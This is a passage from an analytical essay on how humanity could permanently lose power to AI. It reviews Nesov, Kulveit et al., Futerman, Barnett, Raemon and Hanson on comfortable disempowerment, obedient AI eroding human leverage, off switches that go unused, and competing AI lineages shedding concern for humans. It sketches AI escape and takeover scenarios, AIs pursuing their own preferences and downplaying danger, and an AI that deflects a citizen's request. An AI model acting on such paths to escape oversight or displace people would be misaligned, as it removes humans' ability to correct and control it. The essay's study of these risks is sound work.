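But after aristocratic families lost their privilege, their descendants still had the same opportunities as everyone else and could become engineers, voters or prime ministers. Nesov objects to a future in which humans have no such opportunities. He doesn't expect it to be easy for a person to grow into a far more capable being, and compares it to achieving world-class success today. If AIs allowed people to grow in this way, humans could lose most of their power without being permanently disempowered.

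Comfortable disempowerment also depends on the AIs' continued goodwill, because humans could do nothing if the AIs stopped supporting them. If the chance of that were 1% per century, humanity would have only a 37% chance of still being supported after 10,000 years. Nesov expects the AIs to keep their values stable, which would make the risk much smaller, but Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that humans would survive a handover of power for long.

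In the discussion of Soares's essay, a critic argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The critic thought it would be misleading to warn people that everyone will die if the more likely danger is the loss of those galaxies. Soares denied misleading anyone, since he does expect AI to kill everyone. He also doubted that most people, if they thought about it carefully, would care only about pleasant lives for themselves and their families.

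The critic is right that the two losses need separate warnings. But people can care most about their own lives and still want their descendants to be free to decide their own future. A permanent limit takes that choice away, even from descendants who would have been happy to live within it. This is a good reason to count comfortable disempowerment as a bad outcome, though it seems far less bad than extinction. Someone who values only the quality of people's lives could reasonably disagree.

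### How the answer changes the number of bad futures

Nesov gave three rough probabilities when a reader asked what he expected by default. The 77% for permanent disempowerment in the next table is what remains after subtracting them from 100%.

| Outcome | Nesov's estimate | If disempowerment is bad | If comfortable disempowerment is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe | 2% | Good | Good |
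| Permanent disempowerment | 77% | Bad | Good |
| Humanity survives in a form that people would reject | 1% | Bad | Bad |
| Extinction | 20% | Bad | Bad |
| All bad outcomes | | 98% | 21% |

These estimates are for AGI that arrives soon, whether or not a long delay follows. If they also hold when superintelligence comes late, they can change whether most long timelines end badly for anyone who measures timelines by when superintelligence arrives. Suppose that 40% of long-timeline futures are of Nesov's kind, and that AGI itself is late in the other 60%, which have a 54% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the 2022 forum median. About 67% of long timelines then end badly if all disempowerment counts as bad, but only 36% do if comfortable disempowerment is acceptable. The 36% could be lower, because some of the outcomes counted as catastrophes in the forum estimate may also have been comfortable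 disempowerment.

If a timeline's length is measured by when AGI arrives, all of Nesov's futures are short. With a 2% chance of a good outcome for early AGI and 54% for late AGI, most good outcomes have long timelines provided late AGI is at least 4% likely. If comfortable disempowerment counts as a good outcome, early AGI goes well 79% of the time. Late AGI would then have to be at least 44% likely to account for half of good outcomes, even if it always went well.

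The answer also affects what people should try to achieve during the delay. Let v be the value of permanent disempowerment on a scale where extinction is 0 and a future in which humanity gets a large share is 1. Halving Nesov's 20% risk of extinction would shift ten percentage points of probability from extinction to disempowerment, a gain of 0.10 × v. Doubling his 2% chance of a large share would shift two points from disempowerment to that outcome, a gain of 0.02 × (1 − v). The first gain is larger if v is above one sixth. Someone who thinks a comfortable, powerless humanity has lost half of what matters should therefore work first on preventing extinction, while someone who thinks it has lost 99% should bargain for a larger share.

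## Decades of obedient AI and the gradual loss of human influence

Nesov's cautious AGIs have their own goals, but humans could also lose their influence to AIs that do what their operators ask, over decades in which AI improves slowly and spreads through society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit et al. argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to function. That need disappears as AI takes over the work.

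People influence these systems through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, but also just by being necessary to them. A government that lets its people starve loses its workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and eventually falls. Kulveit and his co-authors suspect that this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

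### An economy that doesn't need workers

Workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The economy is therefore largely people making things for other people, who can afford them because they work too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI can do almost any mental task, workers will have few others to move to.

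Firms have good reasons to switch to AI even if nobody wants people to lose influence. They can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power, and they pay no minimum wage or social contributions for it. A firm that insists on human review may lose customers to a faster one. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so AI replaces those skills sooner.

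Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can lose their wages without losing their income. If AIs own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't force those owners to give AIs any property, because an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated but still belong to humans.

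Kulveit replied that property rights depend on the state, so people who live on investments depend more on its goodwill. Whether people keep their share of a machine economy therefore depends largely on the state. Another defender of the paper pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Duvenaud told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that ownership hadn't helped the English aristocracy much. They owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they missed most of the new wealth.

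### A state that lives on AI-run firms

Suppose a government raises €300 billion a year, €240 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what people buy with them. If a quarter of all workers went on strike for a year, the government would lose €60 billion, a fifth of its revenue. Better schools that made workers 10% more productive would bring in about €24 billion more a year.

Thirty years later, AI-run firms have made the country much richer. The government now raises €1,000 billion, but only €50 billion of it comes from people's work. The same strike would cost it 1.25% of its revenue, and the same improvement in schools would bring in €5 billion. Citizens may receive generous benefits and live better than before, but the government no longer loses much if they are badly educated, leave the country or refuse to work.

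Some countries already live mostly on oil income, and political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. But Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remains one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it.

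An AI-funded state could be more independent of its citizens than any oil state. Oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders and whose families live among the population. AI could do much of their work, and it could predict protests and stop them early. Duvenaud thinks democracies can tolerate disruptive protest partly because most people have to be at work. If 30% or 40% of people had unlimited free time and AI to help them organise, he expects a government would have to restrict protest or collapse.

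One forum commenter argued that soldiers mattered more than workers, because rulers have always needed ordinary people's labour but treated them badly until firearms made mass armies useful. Kulveit answered that one form of power can usually be converted into another. For example, a state with enough oil money can hire mercenaries. If the commenter is right, though, the most dangerous moment is when AI weapons replace soldiers, which could happen long before AI replaces most workers.

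### How culture changes, and how the losses combine

Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out, because the communities that adopted them failed. This limit disappears if AIs can write, spread and preserve ideas without human help. Kulveit and his co-authors give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, which became part of the training text for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

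Davidson thinks human customers would still keep culture in check. People who consume harmful AI content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who did well. Kulveit answered that culture also determines what customers want. He noted that even today people with almost no money can influence a billionaire's opinions through anonymous social media accounts.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human influence starts with culture. People's values affect how they vote, their votes affect how governments regulate AI, and weak regulation lets more AI into culture. The paper claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results, but it cites a 2014 book chapter for this, which is thin evidence for such a large claim.

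In Kulveit's account, the process can start anywhere. A company that profits from automation can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to repair the damage can also move it elsewhere. If the state replaces lost wages with benefits, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. A tax on AI has the same weakness, because it makes AI the state's main source of income. *Position* recommends that governments introduce such a tax soon, while they still have reasons to care about their citizens. The tax would secure the money, but citizens would still need a way to make later governments share it.

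Davidson wondered why three systems that work fairly well today shouldn't keep one another healthy instead. Voters who still have money and rights could regulate companies, and a free press could expose officials who stopped listening. The answer makes a large difference in a simple hypothetical model. Suppose that AI removes one percentage point of people's original influence each year. In one version, the accumulated loss also grows by 5% each year because the systems damage one another. In another, healthy institutions repair 5% of it each year.

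| Influence lost after | 15 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions repair part of the loss | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| The systems don't affect one another | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Each loss speeds the others | 22% | 66% | 100% |

If institutions repair the damage, people lose at most 20% of their influence, however long AGI takes to arrive. If each loss causes further losses, people have no influence left after 37 years. The three cases look fairly similar after 15 years, so even good measurements might not show early on which case a society was in.

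### Why the loss might be permanent, or fatal

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that dependence on AI doesn't have to end in permanent disempowerment, because people may still have realistic ways to restore their influence. Kulveit and his co-authors think AI could take those options away. Tyrannies have fallen because they needed people who could rebel or stop cooperating. A state with AI police and AI officials wouldn't have this weakness, and its laws might become too complex for anyone to challenge without help from AI.

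Duvenaud expects a long and pleasant period first, because goods and services become cheap and nobody gains much by taking more power away from people. The danger comes when the machine economy runs short of land or energy. If it occupied 1% of usable land and that share doubled every five years, it would need all of the land after about 33 years, but half would still be free five years earlier. People who had lived comfortably for decades would then have to compete for space with firms that could use it far more profitably. Duvenaud imagines that others might come to see it as criminally wasteful to keep an acre for a few humans when it could support millions of digital minds.

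Ryan Greenblatt doubts that competition would go so far, because keeping people alive is cheap. He estimates that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output today, and the share would shrink as the economy grew. A country that could grow by 10% a year by investing everything it produced would still grow by 9.9% if it spent 1% of its output on its people. After 50 years, it would be only about 4% smaller than a rival that invested everything. If its people always consumed 30% of output, it would grow by 7% a year and end up a quarter of the rival's size. Competition is therefore a much greater threat to people's share of wealth than to their survival.

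### Asking an aligned AI for advice

Aligning each AI with its operator wouldn't necessarily prevent people from losing influence. Every AI might follow its instructions while firms and governments, acting on their own incentives, needed people less and less. Kulveit and his co-authors admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

Greenblatt thinks that aligned AIs would make the problem much easier. Before changing how a company or country works, the people in charge could ask their AIs what would happen. Shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their power, so they would reject a change that would take it away from all of them. Greenblatt worries that a few people might use AI to seize power from everyone else, but he doesn't see how all humans would lose power.

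Kulveit answers that leaders have less personal control than this assumes. A prime minister or chief executive spends much of the day serving the institution, and often sincerely believes in what it needs. Government AIs would probably serve the government as an institution. If they obeyed the president personally, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship. Kulveit also imagines a citizen whose AI tells him that only a massive reform of government can save human influence. The AI then refuses to help him destabilise the government, because that would be illegal, and offers him advice on his mental health.

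Another defender of the paper described two competing groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other adds that humans must stay in charge. The defender expects the first group to win and its humans to lose control. Greenblatt replied that the second group's AI could use nearly all the same methods without humans approving every decision, as long as humans eventually decide how to use what the AI gains.

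The disagreement is partly about whether people can keep ultimate control of something they no longer run. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in it. A critic pointed out that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and his son James II lost his throne. The example shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing real power, but it is poor evidence that they lose that power without conflict.

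One co-author of the paper says he isn't certain that personal AIs would fail. For him, the main question is whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together. For instance, if several states in an arms race each had an excellent AI diplomat, they might agree to stop, or they might all bargain harder.

### The demand for a concrete story

A reader of Kulveit's paper could picture power passing to a few people or to misaligned AIs, but couldn't picture every human losing it in the way the paper describes. A co-author replied that humans could be severely disempowered without any takeover, and expected limits on AI rights to be the first safeguard to weaken. Still unconvinced, the reader asked for a simple scenario, even an exaggerated one, in which every step was plausible and AIs ended up in control while people starved. The reader asked why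 a politician wouldn't win by promising to stop it if people were going hungry while the economy built golden statues of AI gods.

Davidson has the same doubts, but he tried to write the missing scenario. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several political blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models. AIs that sometimes follow their own preferences sell well. People begin to say that they have no right to judge what an AI wants, or that they don't care what happens in twenty years. They also prefer AIs that play down the danger. People who object to these changes start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

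Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected. But the AIs in it have preferences of their own, so they aren't fully obedient. He still thinks a future in which AI is technically aligned and every human loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Whether power goes to AIs or to a handful of people matters less for the claim that most long timelines end badly than for how to prevent those outcomes. If a few rulers hold power permanently, nearly everyone else has lost the ability to decide humanity's future, and the calculation based on Forethought's estimates already counted that as a bad outcome. Prevention differs because a law against coups would do little about a market that nobody controls.

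### AIs that people could still switch off

Gideon Futerman went further than most defenders of the theory by assuming that engineers know how to build powerful AIs that always shut down when asked. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), a summary of his research project, describes eight ways people could still permanently lose their influence.

| What happens | Why the off switch doesn't help |
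|---|---|
| Power passes to a few people | They control the switches and like things as they are |
| Owners give power to AIs | They think shutdown is immoral, trust the AIs more than people, or fear that rivals will misuse the switch |
| Somebody builds a misaligned AI after all | The method that made earlier AIs safe fails on a stronger one |
| Legislators give AIs rights | Shutdown becomes illegal, and AIs may own property or vote |
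| AI-made culture changes people's values | People and their AI advisers come to oppose shutdown |
| Society can't manage without AI | Shutdown would cause a disaster, and no backup works |
| Competition punishes caution | Organisations that use the switch lose to those that never do |
| People can't coordinate | Each owner wants the others to switch off first |

Futerman thinks several of these would probably happen together. For example, firms that profit from AI might exaggerate the dangers of shutdown, which would make an agreement harder to reach. OpenAI already has a shutdown switch in Control Room, but Futerman argues that a working switch is useless if the consequences of pressing it are too severe for anyone to accept.

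The list partly meets the demand for concrete stories, but it has no estimates of how likely they are. The stories also depend on how coordination works. Futerman compares owners to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, and says they might play only once. Davidson thinks the leaders of a few companies and countries would face the same choice many times, so they could reward cooperation and punish betrayal.

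David Manheim complained that Futerman never says how much control people have now. In a democracy, a majority can't simply make a company turn off a data centre. If disempowerment means losing such control, people may have had little of it to lose. Nesov asked which civilisation people would have to control. He thinks humanity could avoid disempowerment if it governed itself and had plenty of resources, even if it didn't govern the AIs around it. By that standard, a treaty that gave humans secure territory might be enough.

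### Violent and peaceful disempowerment

Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labour, thinks it would be bad if AIs took power from humans by force. But if people willingly transferred it through law and trade, he thinks the result would probably be good, or at least neutral.

The gradual handover described in the opening section, in which people retire and the AIs' values drift, comes from a 2023 comment in which Barnett called it very bad. He now says he chose his words poorly and should have distinguished violent from peaceful disempowerment. The handover is still his best guess for how AI could go wrong.

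Barnett is optimistic mainly because a good legal system can keep weak parties safe. Any individual is powerless against the rest of society, but most people don't live in fear of it, because the law protects them. Retired people live without working, and everybody might one day live on investments, state benefits, gifts from relatives, or wages from jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a human. AIs might also deserve moral consideration, so their gain could partly make up for humanity's loss. Barnett adds that faster AI progress could save billions of lives through better medicine.

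Critics asked what would happen if AIs legally bought the farmland people need for food. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, but he expects there to be so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. Another critic asked why superintelligent AIs would keep obeying human law, when chimpanzees could never have made a law that stopped humans from taking their land.

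The comparison with retired people is weaker than it looks, because they can vote, and their children and neighbours expect to retire too. The people who make and enforce the law therefore share an interest in protecting pensions. AIs that ran the economy and the courts might have no such interest. Barnett's distinction helps to show what is wrong with a violent takeover, but a peaceful transfer of power can be just as permanent. People who agreed to it would also be deciding for descendants who might want that power back.

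### What wages and other data can show

Kulveit and his co-authors expect labour's share of US output to move towards zero. It is still near 60%, and if it fell by one percentage point a year, it would take 50 years to reach 10%.

However, high wages wouldn't refute them. The paper includes a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Jobs and pay could therefore look healthy until quite late, so the theory makes few predictions that anyone can test soon.

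Surveys of AI adoption usually count how many firms use AI, not how much control those firms have given up. A firm whose employees all draft letters with a chatbot may have given up none, yet such a survey would count it the same as a firm that lets a single program make its largest decisions. Kulveit and his co-authors would rather measure how many major corporate decisions AIs make, how much money AIs spend without supervision, and whether voters can still change policy. According to the summary of Duvenaud's interview, researchers are working on an index of gradual disempowerment. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the concept still needs a formal framework and a clear definition, even for military AI alone.

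*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with language models and suggests an earlier stage of it. Before people compete with independent AIs, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs. These teams might work faster but produce work that reflects values their human members wouldn't express on their own. If the faster teams win, important work could come to reflect human values less, even while humans still do part of it. Researchers could test this now by comparing what people produce with and without AI, but the results would provide little evidence about whether governments still listen to voters.

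### What extra decades would change

If AGI is late, AI research and probably much other work will still need people until at least 2040. Workers whose tasks AI can't do may become more valuable as everything around them gets cheaper, as in the model where wages rise before they collapse. The decades before AGI could be the best time to bargain. Citizens could demand shares in AI companies, constitutional rights to an income and limits on automated policing while strikes are still effective. Norway's experience suggests that such protections work best if they are in place before the money arrives.

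Davidson adds that people can watch a gradual danger develop and respond when they understand it better, with help from AI, so he would leave most of the work on it until later. AI progress may also stall from time to time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume it won't. A ten-year slump would give courts, schools and tax systems time to catch up.

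In the pessimistic case, people might not use this time because nothing would alarm them. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed an attack and an escape, but obedient AI produces no such accidents. Each small step would make life easier, and the people who profited from it would have more money to defend the next one. Skills would also disappear, because after 40 years almost everyone who had once done a job without AI would have retired. Switching the AI off would then be much harder than at the start.

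The greater the other risks, the less likely gradual disempowerment has to be for most long timelines to end badly. Forethought's estimates combined with the Metaculus forecast gave AGI in 2045 about a 60% to 64% chance of a good outcome, but this excluded gradual disempowerment. If gradual disempowerment ruined more than about 17% to 22% of the futures that would otherwise end well, fewer than half of all futures with AGI in 2045 would end well.

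Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70% to 80%, though this includes causes other than gradual disempowerment. One commenter on Kulveit's paper gave about 40% to gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power that ends democracy, but Forethought's figures already cover part of that risk. If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment adds only a few percentage points of risk and changes little. But a one in four chance of it would be enough to conclude that most of these futures end badly, even for someone less pessimistic than Duvenaud.

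## A safe start followed by unrestrained competition

People could also lose control after the dangerous years seem to be over. Suppose AGI arrives, no AI seizes power, and the first superintelligent systems are fairly kind. In the 2025 essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, LessWrong writer Raemon argues that ordinary human life would probably still end 10 to 80 years later. He expects AIs to compete for resources until the ones that remain no longer care about humans. His argument doesn't depend on institutions ceasing to need people.

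### What Raemon grants

Raemon grants much of what optimists hope for:

- Superintelligence has a fair chance of treating people somewhat kindly.
- Experiments on AI of nearly human level show reasonably well how somewhat stronger systems will behave.
- People tighten their control over superhuman AIs, and use them to build defences against any AI that tries to improve itself explosively.
- The new economy has something like property rights, and Earth starts out as a protected zone.

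Raemon assumes that people don't fully solve alignment before groups of powerful but only partly aligned AIs come to dominate the solar system, because they can't trust the AIs clever enough to find a solution. He also assumes that governments won't agree to halt AI or to control takeoff together. He considers this set of assumptions unrealistic, and thinks 80 years is very unrealistic even if they hold.

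The prediction could come true even if AIs don't kill everyone. People might die out, move into computers without clearly agreeing to it, or change themselves faster than they would like to keep up. At best, some would escape to deep-space habitats that AIs later consume.

One critic replied that many optimists expect AIs to turn out to be aligned even though nobody will ever prove it. Raemon said he wasn't arguing against that view in his essay. His estimate therefore applies only if early AIs are kind but not reliably so, and it is not an estimate of how likely that is.

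### Why kind AIs might have unkind successors

The argument comes largely from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson (2003) wrote that nobody can take over from evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe.

Digital minds can copy and change themselves, so a mind and its line of copies and successors, called a lineage here, can go through many generations in a year. Some lineages will seek resources harder than others, and in Raemon's scenario no authority is strong enough to restrain them. This hardly matters while there is plenty for everyone. But once the free resources of the solar system are gone and rivals are competing for the rest of the universe, a lineage can grow only if others get less. Lineages that use resources for anything besides growth, such as protecting slow and unproductive humans, fall behind.

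The first AIs might edit themselves so they are never tempted to take what humans own. Their successors would have to stay that way too, and Raemon thinks a single greedy lineage is enough to start the process.

Hanson calls the present the "Dream Time". For most of history, extra food led to more people, so most people stayed near subsistence. In the past few centuries wealth has grown faster than population, so rich societies can be kind and can survive their mistakes. In *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson recalls his earlier point that groups such as the Hutterites, a Christian community with large families, already grow much faster than their neighbours. He expects our distant descendants to live closer to subsistence again. The Hutterites haven't become a majority, but human generations last decades. Digital minds might copy themselves in seconds, so the fastest-growing ones could outnumber the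 rest much sooner.

### How a small lineage overtakes the rest

Suppose a greedy lineage starts with 1% of all resources in use and grows by 20% a year, while everyone else grows by 10%. Each year its resources, compared with everyone else's, increase by a factor of 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. If s is the starting share, g the lineage's growth rate and h everyone else's, the time until it holds half is

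T = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h)).

This gives 4.595/0.087, or about 53 years. The lineage's share is 2.4% after ten years, 12% after 30, and 91% after 80. The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Time until the lineage holds half |
|---|---|
| None | 53 years |
| It starts with a millionth of the total | 159 years |
| It grows by 100% a year and the rest by 50% | 16 years |
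| The rest grow by 19% | 549 years |
| An authority limits its growth to 10% | Never |
| Each year, 9% of the lineage stops being greedy | Never |

The process in the example continues only while the difference in growth lasts, nobody enforces a limit, and successors inherit the behaviour. Britain's growth advantage didn't last. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. That share later fell as other countries industrialised.

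But others can catch up by becoming greedy too. If they grow by 19% because they have copied the lineage's methods, the lineage stays small for centuries while its behaviour spreads.

Enforcement is easiest early on, because a greedy lineage holds only 2.4% of all resources after ten years but has as much as the authority after 53. The lineage would also stop gaining if more than about 8.3% of it lost the greedy trait each year, but computers copy information very accurately, so this probably wouldn't happen by accident. Accurate copying could also keep a kind lineage kind, provided nobody changes it on purpose.

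A falling share doesn't have to hurt anyone at first, since after 53 years the other lineages are still about 156 times as rich as they were at the start. The danger comes when resources run out. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts today. If that use grew by 20% a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth after about 50 years, and the Sun's entire output after about 168. Using all of the Sun's output within 80 years would require growth of about 47% a year. Raemon's dates therefore require either very fast growth or a fight over Earth long before the solar system is full.

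### What kindness costs a lineage

Competition removes kindness toward humans quickly only if that kindness slows growth substantially. Based on Greenblatt's estimate of the cost of feeding everyone, a lineage that protected humans would grow by 9.9% a year instead of 10%. A rival that started at the same size but didn't protect them would take about 760 years to become twice as large. If protecting humans reduced the lineage's growth by only a billionth, as Nesov's view of a mature superintelligence suggests it might, this would take more than seven billion years. Faster growth would shorten these times, but Raemon's argument is weaker if protecting humans slows growth less.

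Kindness might still disappear by accident. When AIs redesign their successors to perform better, each change could remove some concern for humans, and competition wouldn't restore it because that concern doesn't help a lineage grow. Raemon also imagines AIs that still value subtle things but don't mind if later generations value them less, and so wouldn't spend resources on preventing the loss.

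### Empires, farmers and islands

To support his case, Raemon cites empires conquering their neighbours, Europeans dividing up Africa, a stronger country forcing a weaker one to allow the opium trade, and the United States taking land from Native Americans. He admits he has simplified these stories, and adds that he found it hard to leave the native creatures alone even in a video game.

The examples show that ordinary human morality often fails to protect weaker groups. They are weaker evidence about selection, because the conquerors weren't the product of many generations of competition that favoured greed. One commenter concluded that a large enough difference in power would endanger most people even if the AIs obeyed a few humans. Another pointed to decolonisation as a sign that moral reflection can reverse such behaviour. But colonised peoples could fight and go on strike, and humans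 might have no comparable way to pressure superintelligent AIs.

Assadi's main example, the spread of farming, fits the argument better. Farming feeds more people per hectare than hunting and gathering, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers moved, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and suffered more disease, so most people probably wouldn't have chosen this change if given the choice. Assadi calls a future an "evolutionary future" if competition pushes it in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

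Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them until ships improved. Humans might survive similarly if they could defend some region of space. A commenter on Raemon's essay thought that a perfect defence would prevent extinction, but that humanity would still lose the rest of the universe, which would be permanent disempowerment.

Hanson's own models partly allow for this. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) studies colonists who spread from star to star with no enforceable property rights in the stars ahead. Eventually only those who keep up the highest sustainable speed remain at the frontier. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) describes their lives as hard, with few resources left for luxuries. Behind the frontier, however, Hanson assumes that defending a settled star system takes far fewer resources than conquering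 it, so settlers who stay there can live in many different ways, though long-range weapons might still destroy them.

The model also applies only if behaviour is stable, there are many generations, and colonists vary enough. *Space races* notes that if colonists travel very long distances in a single journey, there are few generations, so competition has less time to change them. Assadi adds that a patient group could expand as fast as everyone else and pursue its other goals once it was safe.

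Hanson gave his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. Raemon uses similar reasoning to predict what will probably happen within decades. This makes Raemon's claim much bolder, though the speed of digital minds could justify part of the difference.

### Agreeing to stop before it is too late

Superintelligent AIs might see where competition was leading and agree to prevent it. Raemon accepts that this would work if the AIs that care about something besides growth are still strong enough to enforce the agreement. He thinks even a year's delay could be too long, because digital minds might go through many generations and hundreds or thousands of years of thought in that time.

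Hanson's model may allow more time to enforce the rules. While the region around Earth is still growing or inventing quickly, later and richer expeditions can overtake colonists who break them. Once growth slows and enough different colonists are racing away, nobody can catch them. The extra time helps only if the AIs near Earth still want to enforce the rules, and Raemon expects their values to change long before anyone reaches another star.

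Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between many powers, or a lasting advantage for defenders. Suppose any one of them would be enough, and nothing else could stop competition. Competition would then decide the future only if all three were absent, and the probability of that is the product of their individual chances of being absent. If each has a 50% chance of being absent, given that the ones before it are absent too, the probability is 12.5%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 51%.

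Assadi doubts that AIs could cooperate almost perfectly, as some people expect, by showing each other their code and proving that they will keep a promise. A system made by machine learning may understand its own workings no better than we understand our brains, and code can mislead even experts who read it. In a 2015 contest, programmers competed to write nuclear inspection software that looked correct but could be used to cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

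### Planning for a future nobody can foresee

Another commenter asked what someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have done to make sure everything went well. They might have predicted trains and ships, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. The commenter thought any detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed, and drastic steps would probably have made things worse. A central power strong enough to control the future might also be cruel, and no one could escape it.

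Raemon agreed that people can't plan the whole route. He gave the example of the cotton gin, which was meant to make slavery less bad but greatly expanded it instead. He still thought people could reason about which plans might work. He also allowed that humanity might muddle its way to lasting safeguards, but claimed that muddling through isn't safe without them.

The safeguards Raemon has in mind would have to stop greedy lineages forever while allowing strange and valuable changes that nobody has thought of yet. Hanson objects that this would take an absurd amount of power and could lead to stagnation. Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a world government would decay without competitors. Raemon replies that this is why the problem is hard.

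He considered a plan with less central control, in which people send digital copies of human minds to every reachable star before greedy AIs can follow. He wasn't satisfied with it because the copies might have to fight a destructive war later, and some would probably create other minds and treat them horribly.

### Hanson's case for letting descendants change

Hanson doesn't think such changes have to be bad. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that people should free their artificial descendants to adapt and choose what they become. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes and criticises a passage in which he says natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones. But a person can accept this account of where instincts come from and still care about other things.

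His stronger argument is that people treat AIs and future humans inconsistently. Future humans will also develop values that we would find strange, but few people want to control them forever. *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* interprets him as saying that people fear AIs more than future humans only out of loyalty to their own group. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* replied that earlier humans wouldn't approve of such drift among their own descendants either, and that AI makes the problem more urgent because everything changes much faster.

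Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* includes an exchange in which someone called Katja worries about AIs that want only profit. Hanson answers that people already want profit. Katja replies that people mostly want it for something else, such as being liked. Competition might remove those reasons while preserving the pursuit of profit.

Competition might even remove consciousness. Assadi describes a possibility Bostrom raised, that digital minds lose all experience because it doesn't help them compete. Raemon thinks intelligent strategy would survive, since a lineage needs it to win, but sees no strong reason to expect that feelings would too. Without feelings, even someone who would gladly give the universe to AIs might think the result worthless. If feelings did survive, Hanson believes his frontier colonists could find happiness and value in hard lives, but ordinary humans would have lost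 their future either way.

### What a slower takeoff leaves unsolved

Longer timelines may bring a slower takeoff, which would give people more time to stop a misaligned AI. Raemon's scenario already includes this benefit, and humans still lose. If AGI arrived in 2045, his range would run from 2055 to 2125.

This also weakens an assumption behind the case for waiting. McAleese expected an aligned superintelligence to stop other dangers from building up. In Raemon's scenario, nobody has an AI that is both strong and trustworthy enough to do that, so danger keeps accumulating after AGI arrives. A restraint on competition that has a 1% chance of failing each year has only a 45% chance of lasting 80 years, which rises to 92% if the yearly chance of failure is 0.1%.

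Many of these futures are also cases of gradual disempowerment, so this risk doesn't simply add to the others. A dictatorship that controlled every AI would prevent this kind of competition, but it would still be a bad outcome.

People could use the decades before a late AGI to agree on who may copy digital minds, who checks their successors and who may claim resources in space. No lineage would yet be rich enough to resist such rules. Hanson wrote in his "Dream Time" essay that a few decisions about coordination might permanently change our descendants' options, in a passage quoted by First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association*.

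Waiting could also make the rules harder to enforce, because cheaper computers would let more people create digital minds. Even if the rules covered 99.9999% of all resources, a greedy lineage that held the remaining millionth would take only three times as long to gain half of the total as one that started with 1%.
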